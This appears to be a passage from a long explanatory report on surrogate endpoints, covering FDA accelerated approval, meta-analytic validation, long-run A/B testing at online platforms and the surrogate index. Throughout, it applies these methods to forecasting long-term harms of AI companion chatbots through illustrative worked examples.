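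Trials of drugs that lower blood pressure in quite different ways support its use as an early measure. This variety is reassuring because a harmful side effect of one drug is unlikely to recur in all the others. But blood pressure does not show which drug is best. In a large trial called ALLHAT, investigators stopped doxazosin treatment early because patients taking it developed heart failure about twice as often as patients taking an older drug, a diuretic. The two drugs had lowered blood pressure by nearly the same amount.

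A plausible mechanism does not distinguish these successes from the failures, since cardiologists had one for extra heartbeats too. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (2020) points instead to diseases that develop along several causal pathways and treatments that act in several ways. Both problems are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance.

A more useful difference is that investigators had checked the successful surrogates against late outcomes. They had done this in trials for blood pressure, whereas the 1983 review had found no sign that the heart-rhythm drugs saved lives. HIV researchers could check viral load quickly because untreated AIDS killed many people soon. One of the meta-analyses of viral load used progression to AIDS or death after just 48 weeks as its outcome. Researchers who suspect that a chatbot causes harm after five years cannot check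 an early measure that quickly.

The size of the effect also matters. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed regulatory and clinical experts, as well as people from drug companies, insurers and patient groups. The interviewees regarded a large effect on the surrogate as a good sign that later trials would confirm the benefit. Side effects are less likely to cancel out the benefit of suppressing a deadly virus than the benefit of slightly delaying a tumour's growth.

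### How good is the evidence for accepted surrogates?

Since 2018, the FDA has published a table of surrogate endpoints that it has accepted or would accept. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) reports that the agency uses surrogates for more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group.

*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), by Joshua Wallach, Joseph Ross and colleagues, examines the evidence for 37 surrogates in the table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. The researchers searched for meta-analyses that compared treatments' effects on each surrogate with their effects on patients' health, and found none for 22 of the 37. The FDA considered 17 of those 22 good enough for ordinary approval, which does not oblige the company to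 confirm the benefit afterwards.

For the other 15 surrogates, the team found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairs of a surrogate and an outcome. Researchers had calculated a correlation, or its square, for 59 of these pairs. The team classed only 10 of the 59 results as strong, meaning a correlation of at least 0.85 or an R² of at least 0.72.

A surrogate can be good even without a meta-analysis. The 22 surrogates without one include a standard blood test for an underactive thyroid and the disappearance of the hepatitis C virus from the blood, which are both very close to the diseases themselves. In response to the study, FDA officials said they consider much more than published meta-analyses, including the agency's own analyses of trial data. Ross answered that they should publish that evidence so other scientists can judge it. His request seems reasonable, since companies use the table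 to design their trials.

Even strong evidence for a surrogate may support only some of its uses. In *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses* (Craven, 2024), Ross names protein in the urine as a valid surrogate for a group of kidney diseases. According to the physician's commentary, the supporting meta-analysis covered only one of those diseases.

Surrogates for cancer drugs don't appear to be better supported. The Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tested them, only one of which found a strong correlation with how long patients lived.

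### How accelerated approval works

Accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve drugs on early evidence and require proof later, is a useful precedent for releasing AI products the same way. The FDA introduced it in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying before trials of promising drugs could finish. It covers drugs for serious conditions with few good treatments.

A company must show that its drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. *A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points* explains that strong biological or epidemiological reasoning can be enough to meet this standard, while a validated surrogate also needs robust evidence from trials. The company then has to run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail.

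Companies have often been slow to finish confirmatory trials. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and the end of 2021. In 2022, government inspectors found that the trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and late for 35 of those. Patients have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo or an older treatment if their doctor can already prescribe the new drug. Companies also have little financial reason to hurry. Ravi Parikh and colleagues examined 29 uses of cancer drugs and found that prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval but by only 1 point after full approval, so most doctors who were going to adopt a drug had done so before its benefit was confirmed.

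In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to make companies carry out confirmatory trials. The agency can now require a company to have its trial under way before approval, and companies must report on progress every 180 days instead of once a year. In a study of earlier cancer approvals, companies that already had a trial running at approval took a median of 3.1 years to confirm a benefit, compared with 5.5 years for those that did not. But companies with better drugs may have been more willing to start early, so the rule alone might not save as much time.

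The law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Only three companies have contested a withdrawal. Before the law, removing bevacizumab's breast cancer use took 11 months and removing Makena took 30. Afterward, removing Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide), a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, took seven months. The evidence on Pepaxto was still open to interpretation. BioWorld reported in September 2023 that European regulators had backed wider use of the drug based on the same trial that led the FDA to seek its removal.

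### The record up to 2026

Two studies led by Ian Liu followed drugs after accelerated approval:

| | Cancer uses approved 2013–2017 | Other products approved 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 46 | 50 |
| Converted to full approval | 29 | 19 |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 3 |
| Still awaiting a decision | 7 | 28 |

The first column comes from *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits* (Hayes, 2024), and the second from *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* (AJMC, 2025). There had been more than five years to confirm the benefit of each cancer drug, but some of the other products were very new.

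Full approval did not always mean that a drug had been shown to benefit patients. Of the 29 cancer uses converted to full approval, 14 helped people live longer (seven of these also improved quality of life), six improved only quality of life, and nine had shown neither benefit. In total, 20 of the original 46 uses (43%) had a demonstrated benefit. Among the other products, 10 of the 19 conversions relied on surrogates again, and seven products used the same measure as for their first approval.

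Researchers disagree about whether confirmation has become faster. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), the time to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years over the period that Liu and his team studied. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs in which the average fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. The two analyses cover different periods, and averages for recent approvals can look too short because the slowest drugs have not yet been confirmed. In both analyses, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from more than nine years to between three and four.

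Withdrawals have also become more common. In a version from before Tazverik's removal, the FDA's *Withdrawn* lists 31 cancer-related uses that lost accelerated approval, 23 of them in 2021 or later. One older entry is celecoxib (Celebrex), which the FDA approved in 1999 to reduce the number of adenomas in people with an inherited condition. It kept that approval for more than 12 years.

The stricter rules apply only to drugs that go through accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2025. Most were regular approvals, and most relied on surrogates. The share based on how many patients' tumours shrank rose from 10% in 2006–2010 to 42.6% in 2021–2025, while the share based on how long patients lived fell from 40% to 18.7%. A company that gets regular approval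 on a surrogate avoids accelerated approval's requirement to confirm the drug's benefit.

### Tazverik

In 2020, the FDA granted accelerated approval to tazemetostat (Tazverik) for a rare sarcoma and for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. Doctors already knew that the drug might cause new blood cancers, which had developed in 1.7% of patients. In a confirmatory trial, they developed in 18 of 318 patients on the drug (5.7%) and in nobody in the control group, according to the FDA. Three of the 18 died.

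Most of the patients who developed these cancers had taken the drug for one to three years, and some cases appeared after patients had stopped treatment. The first case appeared after seven and a half months, so a trial that ended at six months would have missed all 18.

On 9 March 2026, Ipsen (2026) announced that it was withdrawing the drug from all its markets. The FDA formally ended its approval on 22 June (PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026)). The confirmatory trial led to the withdrawal, but only after the drug had been on sale for about six years.

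Tazverik was dangerous whether or not shrinking a tumour predicts a longer life. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that surrogates are chosen to predict a treatment's benefit, not to reveal its risks. The trial detected the increase because it had a control group and followed patients long enough. Its safety committee could protect the participants but not people taking the drug outside the trial.

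### Is earlier access worth the risk?

Defenders of accelerated approval can name drugs that reached patients years earlier because of it, including early HIV treatments and imatinib (Gleevec) for a form of leukaemia. Merck says patients got its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) about three years sooner. One study estimated that by 2022, accelerated approval of cancer drugs had added a total of 263,000 years to the lives of 911,000 patients, an average of about three and a half months each, though some will have gained much more than others. A patient with a fatal disease and no good treatment may sensibly accept a drug that could turn out not to work.

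Critics reply that patients take on that uncertainty, and often large bills, in return for an answer that may never arrive. In *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025), Liu argues that nearly all confirmatory trials should measure a benefit that patients would notice. Once the FDA has granted full approval, he says, it cannot ask for more trials, and a company has little reason to run one that might go badly. Simply pressing companies to finish sooner might make this worse, because Parikh's team found that companies were more likely to finish on time when the FDA had set less rigorous requirements.

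The two sides also disagree about what a failed confirmatory trial means. Doctors often give patients in the control group the new drug once their cancer grows, which can hide a real improvement in survival. But progression-free survival cannot show whether a drug extends life, because some drugs have delayed tumour growth and shortened lives. Trials that also measure quality of life could help, since an improvement in quality of life may appear before patients in the control group switch to the new drug.

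## How is an early measure checked against many past experiments?

The surrogates that served drug regulators well had already passed a test in which investigators compared treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on patients' health. A single trial provides only one such comparison, but around 2000 statisticians worked out how to combine comparisons from many trials. Online platforms, some of which run more than 10,000 experiments a year, now use similar methods to predict from a week or two of data how a change will affect their business months later.

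### Why one trial is not enough

Because the proportion explained is so unreliable, Buyse and Molenberghs proposed replacing it with two numbers. The *relative effect* is the treatment's effect on the late outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the first version of the companion example, the feature led 10 more users in every hundred to cut back on seeing friends and made 3 more persistently lonely, so the relative effect was 0.3. The *adjusted association* measures how strongly the surrogate and the late outcome are associated among people who received the same treatment.

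They calculated both for a trial of interferon in 190 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys eyesight. The late outcome was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months. Interferon made patients worse. At six months, 54% of those on the drug had lost at least two lines, compared with 37% on placebo. At a year, 54% of those on the drug had lost at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo.

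The relative effect, measured in log odds, was 0.94. But its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the true effect at a year could have been anywhere from a fifth to about three times the effect at six months. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would have been 0.73 to 1.20. The adjusted association was much clearer. Among patients on the same treatment, those who had lost two lines at six months had about 18 times the odds of having lost three at a year.

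The other problem is that a single trial, however large, can't show whether the relative effect stays the same from one drug to the next. To forecast what a new drug will do, an investigator has to assume that it does, so that a drug with twice the effect on the surrogate also has twice the effect on the outcome. One trial gives a single point on a graph. A straight line from zero can be drawn through any single point, so the investigator can't tell how far from that line the next drug might fall. In the companion example, the relative effect rose from 0.3 to 0.8 when the feature also did direct harm, and a developer who had tested only the first version would not have known to expect the change.

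### Effects across trials and differences between people

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, extended the method to several trials. Investigators first estimate two numbers in each trial *i*: the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the late outcome, βᵢ. They then plot one against the other and fit a line:

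βᵢ = *a* + *b*αᵢ + remainder

The *trial-level R²* is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line accounts for. If it is 1, a treatment's exact effect on the surrogate is enough to calculate its effect on the outcome. If it is 0, the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict the effect on the outcome.

Buyse and colleagues also report the individual-level R², which is the squared correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among people who were in the same trial and received the same treatment. They call a surrogate valid only if both this and the trial-level R² are close to 1. Neither number requires a treatment to have a statistically significant effect, a requirement that is a serious obstacle to estimating the proportion explained.

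| Disease | Surrogate | Late outcome | Trial-level R² | Individual-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced ovarian cancer | Time until the cancer progressed | Survival time | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Macular degeneration | Change in vision at six months | Change in vision at a year | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ovarian cancer data came from only four trials, too few to fit a line, so Buyse and colleagues treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial, which gave them 50 points. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival, but that it would not save much time because most patients died within a year of their cancer progressing. In macular degeneration, they judged both numbers too low, even though the surrogate was the same measurement as the outcome, taken six months earlier.

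Results at the two levels can conflict, as they did for complete response in breast cancer. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar result for tumour shrinkage, which predicted which patients would live longer but not which treatments would extend life. Likewise, an early sign that identifies chatbot users who are likely to come to harm could be useful for offering them help but not for deciding which version of the product to release.

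### How a high R² can give a poor forecast

Suppose the developer of the companion has tested five redesigns, each meant to keep users in touch with their friends, and has followed the users of each for five years. All five reduced both cutting back and persistent loneliness, compared with the original:

| Redesign | Fall in cutting back at three months | Fall in persistent loneliness at five years |
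|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 1 point |
| B | 4 points | 1 point |
| C | 6 points | 4 points |
| D | 8 points | 3 points |
| E | 10 points | 6 points |

The best-fitting line through these points has a slope of 0.6 and crosses the vertical axis at −0.6. The trial-level R² is 0.8, which would count as strong evidence by the standard Joshua Wallach and his team applied to the FDA's surrogates.

A sixth redesign then reduces cutting back by 5 points. The line predicts that persistent loneliness will fall by 0.6 × 5 − 0.6 = 2.4 points. But the 95% prediction interval, which allows for the scatter of the points and the small number of experiments, runs from a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 1.5 points.

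*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure that makes this weakness visible. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets an investigator predict a real effect on the late outcome, meaning that the whole prediction interval lies on one side of zero. In this example it is about 7.5 points, which only redesigns D and E reached.

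Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, explain where the uncertainty comes from. The variance of a forecast is roughly the sum of three parts:

- error in measuring the new treatment's effect on the surrogate
- error in the line, because the past trials were few or small
- (1 − R²) × the variance of treatments' effects on the late outcome

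R² describes only the last part. If the developer had 50 experiments instead of five, with each result in the table occurring ten times, R² would still be 0.8, but the threshold would fall from 7.5 points to about 3.9. Even an unlimited number of experiments would lower it only to about 3.8. These thresholds also leave out the first part, because they assume that the developer knows exactly how much the new redesign reduces cutting back. In practice, the whole confidence interval for that reduction would have to lie above the threshold.

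Some agencies that decide which drugs to pay for, such as Germany's, set a minimum R², but *Informed decision‐making* notes that the right minimum surely depends on the context. The threshold effect is easier to act on because an evaluator can compare it with the effect that products of that kind usually achieve.

The colorectal cancer study by Buyse and colleagues estimated how much a new treatment must improve an early measure before investigators can predict that it will help patients live longer. In early disease, based on ten trials of chemotherapy regimens with 10,255 patients, the treatment would need to reduce the rate of relapse or death by at least 7%. In advanced disease, based on ten trials with 3,089 patients, it would need to reduce the rate of progression or death by 14%. However, the result for advanced disease depended heavily on one trial of 150 patients, in which the treatment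 had worked extremely well. Without that trial, the correlation between the effects on the early measure and on survival fell from 0.99 to 0.74, and the threshold rose from 14% to 23%. Buyse and colleagues kept the trial because they could find nothing wrong with it.

They concluded that investigators should ideally validate a surrogate on several treatments that differ in how well they work. If every treatment has about the same effect, investigators cannot fit a line relating effects on the surrogate to effects on the final outcome. They suspected that this was why two earlier trials of interferon for colorectal cancer had found a very poor correlation, since interferon had no overall effect on progression or survival. The same problem would arise with the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which warmth affected attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health. Even many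 more trials with that result would not show whether attachment predicts harm.

### Baker's five criteria

Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, combines the statistics with medical judgement. An investigator who has data from earlier trials and wants to use the surrogate alone in a new one should check that:

1. The new trial would not need too many extra people. Predicting the outcome is less precise than observing it, so a trial that relies on the surrogate has to be larger.
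2. The predictions are far enough apart to be informative. Baker divides the range of predicted effects in the earlier trials by the width of a typical prediction interval, and the result should be greater than 1.
3. The new treatment works in a similar way to the earlier ones.
4. Patients will receive similar care after the investigators measure the surrogate.
5. There is a negligible risk of harmful side effects that appear after that point.

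The companion example fails the second criterion. The line's predictions range from 0.6 points for redesign A to 5.4 for redesign E, a spread of 4.8, while the prediction interval in the middle of the range is about 7.6 points wide. The score is therefore about 0.6, despite the R² of 0.8. (Baker's own model forces the line through zero, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no predicted effect on the outcome, but the example would still fail.)

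The last criterion is awkward for delayed harms because it requires evaluators to rule out in advance the kind of harm they are looking for. Baker intended the criteria as a strict standard for definitive treatment recommendations. An evaluator who is only choosing which of several versions to study for longer could reasonably accept a weaker standard.

### What platforms have learned from long experiments

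Large online platforms should be the best place to find out how often early results mislead, because they can run ten comparable experiments in a morning, while drug researchers may wait decades for that many trials. In August 2026, Leif Sigerson and 24 co-authors from technology companies, universities and research organisations published what they know in *Evaluating for the long term*. The paper came out of a day-long workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed and revised propositions that the organisers had drafted.

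Their standard problem is to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm, which decides what users see first, will affect the number of daily users six months later. The data come from an *A/B test*, a randomised experiment in which only some users get the change. Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, but at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or longer.

Most participants thought that reversals between short-run and long-run effects were uncommon. Microsoft researchers had looked for an experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Google has found that short-run effects are usually in the same direction as long-run effects, and a Netflix study of 200 tests is also reassuring. Participants suspected that published accounts exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories.

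This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Microsoft's test would miss any reversal in which either effect was too small to be statistically significant. The workshop reported what its participants believed, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Even if only 1% of experiments reversed, a platform that ran 10,000 a year would have 100 reversals.

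### Where the reversals occur

Most known reversals involve changes to the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money, or prices. Changes to content quality account for the most examples.

| Platform | Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Removed some quality rules from the ranking of a random group's posts | After one month, more activity on most measures | After two years, less activity |
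| Facebook | Sent people only the notifications most relevant to them | Time spent on Facebook fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube | Ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the holdout group |
| Bing | Deliberately made search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | People gradually lost confidence and came back less often |

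In an experiment it called the minimal integrity holdout, Facebook withheld some of its protections from a random set of users, known as a holdout group. The most important of these protections were its rules against clickbait and against "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. Without them, the number of items people saw rose by about 0.4% in the first month. A team that judged the rules by that month would have concluded that they reduced Facebook's traffic and might have scrapped them.

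Bing's early measure was misleading because someone who searches five times may be fascinated or may be failing to find the answer. Long conversations with a chatbot are just as ambiguous.

The other two areas are simpler. Game companies can raise revenue by pressing players to spend more, until the players leave. At Airbnb, short price tests can get the direction of an effect wrong because the best price for a night depends on how far away that night is. This error is a flaw in the test and doesn't involve anyone changing their mind.

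An evaluator should therefore not apply the overall rate of reversals to every change. Most A/B tests are of small adjustments, such as moving a button, that nobody expects to change users' habits. The reversals occurred when a platform showed people more of what they would click on and less of what they would later be glad to have seen. Making a chatbot more flattering resembles those changes much more than it resembles a small adjustment.

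### Effects that keep growing

An effect can keep its sign and still change a lot in size over time. Google ran long experiments on how many advertisements to show, because people who see too many poor ones learn to ignore them. It found that these learned effects rise steeply and then level off, but in some of its experiments on mobile phones they were still growing after many weeks. Pandora, a music service, found that the effects of advertising after a year could be more than double those at two months.

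A curve of this kind has a half-life, the time it takes to reach half of its final size. If the half-life is *h*, the effect at time *t* is:

effect at *t* = final effect × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

Workshop participants estimated that the effect of ranking changes on a social network's number of daily users has a half-life of about a month. By this formula, a one-week test would detect only about 15% of the final effect, and a two-week test about 28%. A platform that has run enough long experiments to know the half-life can correct for this by multiplying the early effect by a constant.

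Nobody knows the half-life of any harm from chatbots. If one had a half-life of two years, a four-week trial would capture less than 3% of it. A harm that eventually reached 0.5 SD, a large effect, would measure about 0.013 SD at the end of the trial. The confidence interval that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional health after four weeks, −0.05 to 0.05 SD, is wide enough to include an effect of that size. Their result would therefore provide almost no evidence about such a harm, even though it would be correct for the four weeks.

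### When chance makes a surrogate look good

Platforms have found that plotting one effect against another can mislead. In any experiment, the two groups differ slightly by chance. If the treatment group happens to contain more sociable people, fewer of them will cut back on seeing friends at three months, and fewer will be lonely at five years. The treatment will appear to have improved both measures. In another experiment, the control group will happen to be more sociable, and both measures will appear to get worse. The points will lie along a rising line even if none of the treatments had any effect. Statisticians call this *correlated measurement error*.

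Companies can demonstrate the problem by shuffling the records of who received the change and then analysing the resulting fake experiments. The true effects are all zero, but the estimated effects on any two related measures will be correlated as strongly as the measures themselves are among individual users. If that correlation is 0.6, a large set of fake experiments will produce a trial-level R² of about 0.36.

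The error can even hide a surrogate that points the wrong way. The covariance between the estimated effects, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, is the sum of two parts:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

Suppose redesigns that improve the early measure more tend to improve the late outcome less, so the true effects have a covariance of −1. If chance errors add +3 when each experiment has 10,000 users, the observed covariance is +2 and the early measure looks like a good surrogate. With 100,000 users, the errors add only +0.3, so the observed covariance is −0.7, which has the correct sign.

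Chance alone could also have produced a trial-level R² close to the individual-level figure of 0.89 in the ovarian cancer analysis by Buyse and colleagues, because many of the hospitals had only 10 to 40 patients. The researchers also fitted a model that separates chance errors from real differences between hospitals. The R² was similar, at 0.95, but its standard error was 0.098 instead of 0.017. The conclusion may well be right, but the data support it less firmly than they appeared to in the first analysis.

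Sigerson and colleagues list several remedies. The simplest is to run larger experiments, although teams within a company compete for users to test on. Analysts can also drop the noisiest early measures, but they may lose one that matters. They can use only the experiments with the strongest effects, but they may then be relying on a few unusual cases. They can also estimate the size of the chance errors and subtract it.

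Another method is to randomly split each experiment's users into two halves, each with its own treatment and control groups. Analysts estimate the effect on the surrogate from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other. An excess of sociable people in one half doesn't affect who is in the other, so chance no longer links the two estimates. However, each estimate uses only half the data.

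A company can also test a decision rule directly, without settling questions of cause. It takes old experiments whose long-run results it knows, applies a rule such as "launch if the early measure improves by 1%", and checks how well the rule would have done. This works as long as future experiments resemble the old ones.

### Which experiments survive

Experiments that run long enough to check an early measure may not be representative, because companies do not choose at random which experiments to continue. Teams usually stop an ordinary experiment early if the effect is very large, so that they can release a great success to everyone or withdraw an obvious failure, and the experiments that last therefore tend to have modest effects. Companies do keep some long-term holdouts, but these are expensive to maintain and usually reserved for the most important changes. Staff may also keep an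 experiment running because they have noticed something that is not in the data.

In the companion example, suppose the developer had stopped redesign A as a disappointment and launched redesign E to everybody at three months, leaving only B, C and D. The slope of the line falls only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.5, but R² drops from 0.8 to 0.43. With only three points, the prediction intervals become so wide that there is no threshold effect. However much a new redesign reduced cutting back, the developer could not predict less loneliness with 95% confidence.

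Stopping an experiment when its early results look bad is often right for the users in it, but it leaves platforms with less long-run data on changes that looked bad than on changes that looked good. They therefore have to assume that the surrogate is equally accurate for good and bad early results. This is a particular problem for safety, because they never learn how much lasting damage a bad early result predicts.

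Participants also generally agreed that a surrogate works only for the type of experiment it was checked on. A surrogate that predicts the long-run effects of changing notifications may be badly wrong about changes to ranking. One participant gave an example of Goodhart's law. If day-7 activity has predicted day-60 activity in past experiments, a team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would then stop predicting day-60 activity.

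### How far this applies to AI assistants

Platforms care about whether people keep using the product and how much money it makes. When Facebook's users became less active after two years, the company could count that as a loss. But if a companion chatbot made people dependent, they would use it more after a month and still more after two years, so the platform would record no reversal and classify the change as a success. The finding that reversals are rare therefore applies only to engagement and revenue. The workshop did not examine how often a product that makes people feel better in its first month makes them feel worse years later.

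The platforms also work on shorter timescales. Their long run is usually a few months, and the longest interval among their published reversals is two years. Their early and late measures are often the same quantity at different times, such as daily use after one week and after six months. That makes prediction easier, though the macular degeneration trial suggests it may still fail. An evaluator who wants to predict how well teenagers will get on with colleagues at 25 has no early version of that outcome to measure.

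The largest obstacle is the lack of long randomised trials. The randomised chatbot trials described earlier mostly lasted a few weeks, and the year-long studies were not randomised. Developers may have longer, unpublished experiments. Without data from such experiments, nobody can calculate a trial-level R² for any late effect of AI use. Even ten long trials might not be enough. When Buyse and colleagues simulated ten small trials that differed little from one another, their software failed to fit the full model more than half the time.

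A developer could start ten five-year experiments at once, using holdout groups, and have ten data points in five years. By then the products would have changed many times. Platforms already face this problem because they often keep updating the version that the treatment group receives. The final result combines the effects of a series of changes, and it is hard to say what any one of them contributed. The next model might also differ too much from the ones tested for their results to apply. Even for drugs, Molenberghs and colleagues say that judging whether earlier results apply is rather subjective.

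Researchers could already test whether early measures predict outcomes over shorter periods. They could run a dozen randomised trials of chatbots that vary in warmth, flattery or how readily they give answers, measuring attachment and loneliness at four weeks and loneliness again at six months. This would show whether the four-week effects predict the six-month ones, and which early measures predict nothing and can be dropped. Platforms have done this for their own outcomes with experiments of similar length. The six-month results would be evidence about harm after five years only if they predicted later outcomes, which only longer trials could test.

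## Can several early measures be combined to forecast a late outcome?

Checking an early measure against many experiments requires late outcomes from all of them, and investigators have none for chatbots. Economists have a method that needs only one short experiment, along with older data that link the early measures to the late outcome. Those data can come from other people, who need not have used the product. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to combine several early measures into a single forecast.

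### How the index works

Suppose a developer gives an AI companion to a random half of a group of 16-year-olds and wants to know how it will affect their well-being at 30. After three months, researchers measure how often the teenagers see friends and how well they do on a test taken without AI. An older study took the same two measurements of 16-year-olds and later recorded their well-being at 30, but none of them had an AI companion.

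From the older study, the investigators calculate the average late outcome *T* for people with each combination of early measures *S* and background characteristics *X*, such as family income:

surrogate index = E(*T* | *S*, *X*)

where E means the average. They use this to predict the well-being at 30 of every teenager in the experiment. The forecast effect is the average prediction for those with the companion minus the average for those without it.

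If the relationship is a straight line, the calculation is short. Say the companion lowers social contact by 0.10 SD and unaided test scores by 0.20 SD. In the older study, each additional SD of contact went with 0.30 SD more well-being at 30 among people with the same test score. Each additional SD on the test went with 0.15 SD more well-being among people with the same amount of contact. The forecast is then:

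0.30 × (−0.10) + 0.15 × (−0.20) = −0.06 SD

Together, the declines in test scores and contact would move an average teenager from the 50th percentile of adult well-being to about the 48th. The two declines contribute equally, because test scores fell twice as much as contact but have half the weight. Without the weights, an evaluator would have to judge how much lost skill is as bad as a given loss of contact.

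### Three assumptions

Athey and colleagues show that the forecast is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- *Unconfounded assignment:* once investigators allow for background characteristics, nothing that affects the outcomes also influences who gets the companion. Randomisation ensures this.
- *Surrogacy:* the early measures together meet the Prentice criterion, so they capture everything the companion does to well-being at 30.
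- *Comparability:* people with the same early measures and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in the experiment as in the older study.

Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because one may reflect an effect that another misses. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them probably bought more. A forecast based on clicks alone would then be far too high for a clickbait advert, which gets many clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. In a chatbot trial, investigators could ask how satisfying people find their friendships as well as how often they see friends, but they could use the answers in the index only if the older study included the same question.

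As with a single surrogate, a direct effect would make the forecast wrong. The investigators could not detect one from their two data sets, because they don't know both the treatment and the late outcome for anyone. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no consequences that such data could test. Investigators can test the index only where someone has already waited for the late outcome.

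### Six quarters of job training

Athey and colleagues ran such a test on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a job-assistance programme for people on welfare in 1980s California. A randomised trial in Riverside compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for it. Over nine years of follow-up, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

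Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results to see whether they could have forecast them. In place of an older study, they used data on 13,725 people from three other Californian sites, ignoring which of them had been in the programme. The early measures were each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of early results | Forecast if the average early effect continues | Forecast from the surrogate index |
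|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters, anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have forecast nearly double the true benefit. The index's forecast at that point was almost exactly right, with a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the estimate from the full nine years.

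This was a fairly easy test because the two groups of people lived in the same state at the same time, and the late outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the first six. Researchers needed the nine-year results to learn that six quarters were enough and that three would have given a forecast a third too low. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that investigators can reuse them for similar programmes.

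Athey and colleagues also used the late outcomes to test the assumptions. After six quarters, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability did fail. People in Riverside did slightly worse than people elsewhere with the same early record. The forecast may have remained accurate because a difference that affects the treated and control groups equally cancels out when their outcomes are subtracted.

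### Forecasts that were too small or too cautious

The index did less well in nine long-running randomised trials from development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever statistical method was used to build it. Its standard errors, however, were about half the size of those from the late outcomes themselves. Missing early measures probably explain part of the error. The error was no smaller where the early measures predicted the late outcome more accurately, which fits the earlier finding that a measure can predict an outcome well and still be a poor surrogate for it.

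The error may come from the index shrinking all effects towards zero. If so, the index would underestimate harms too. An error of 0.05 SD would be nearly as large as the effect forecast for the companion.

Netflix has tried the method on many more experiments, over a much shorter period. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 200 A/B tests, with 1,098 test groups, of algorithms that personalise what members see. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to forecast its average over 63 days, then checked whether Netflix would have made the same decision about launching each change using the forecast as it would have using the actual 63-day average.

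Launch decisions based on the forecasts matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. Of the changes selected using the forecasts, 79% also passed the 63-day test, but this selection included only 65% of all the changes that passed. These figures imply that only about one change in ten passed, so launching nothing would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time.

No change that was forecast to help proved significantly harmful. However, this is an easier test than detecting harm, because a harmful change that was forecast to make no difference would not count as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for missed improvements by running about 53% more of the shorter tests. Running more tests would not make up for a harm that a safety evaluator missed.

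### Where the weights come from

Even if the early measures capture everything a product does, the weights may be wrong, because the older study did not randomly assign those measures. Teenagers who see a lot of their friends may be happier at 30 partly because they had happier homes. A companion that reduced their social contact would not change their homes, so the weight of 0.30 would exaggerate the harm.

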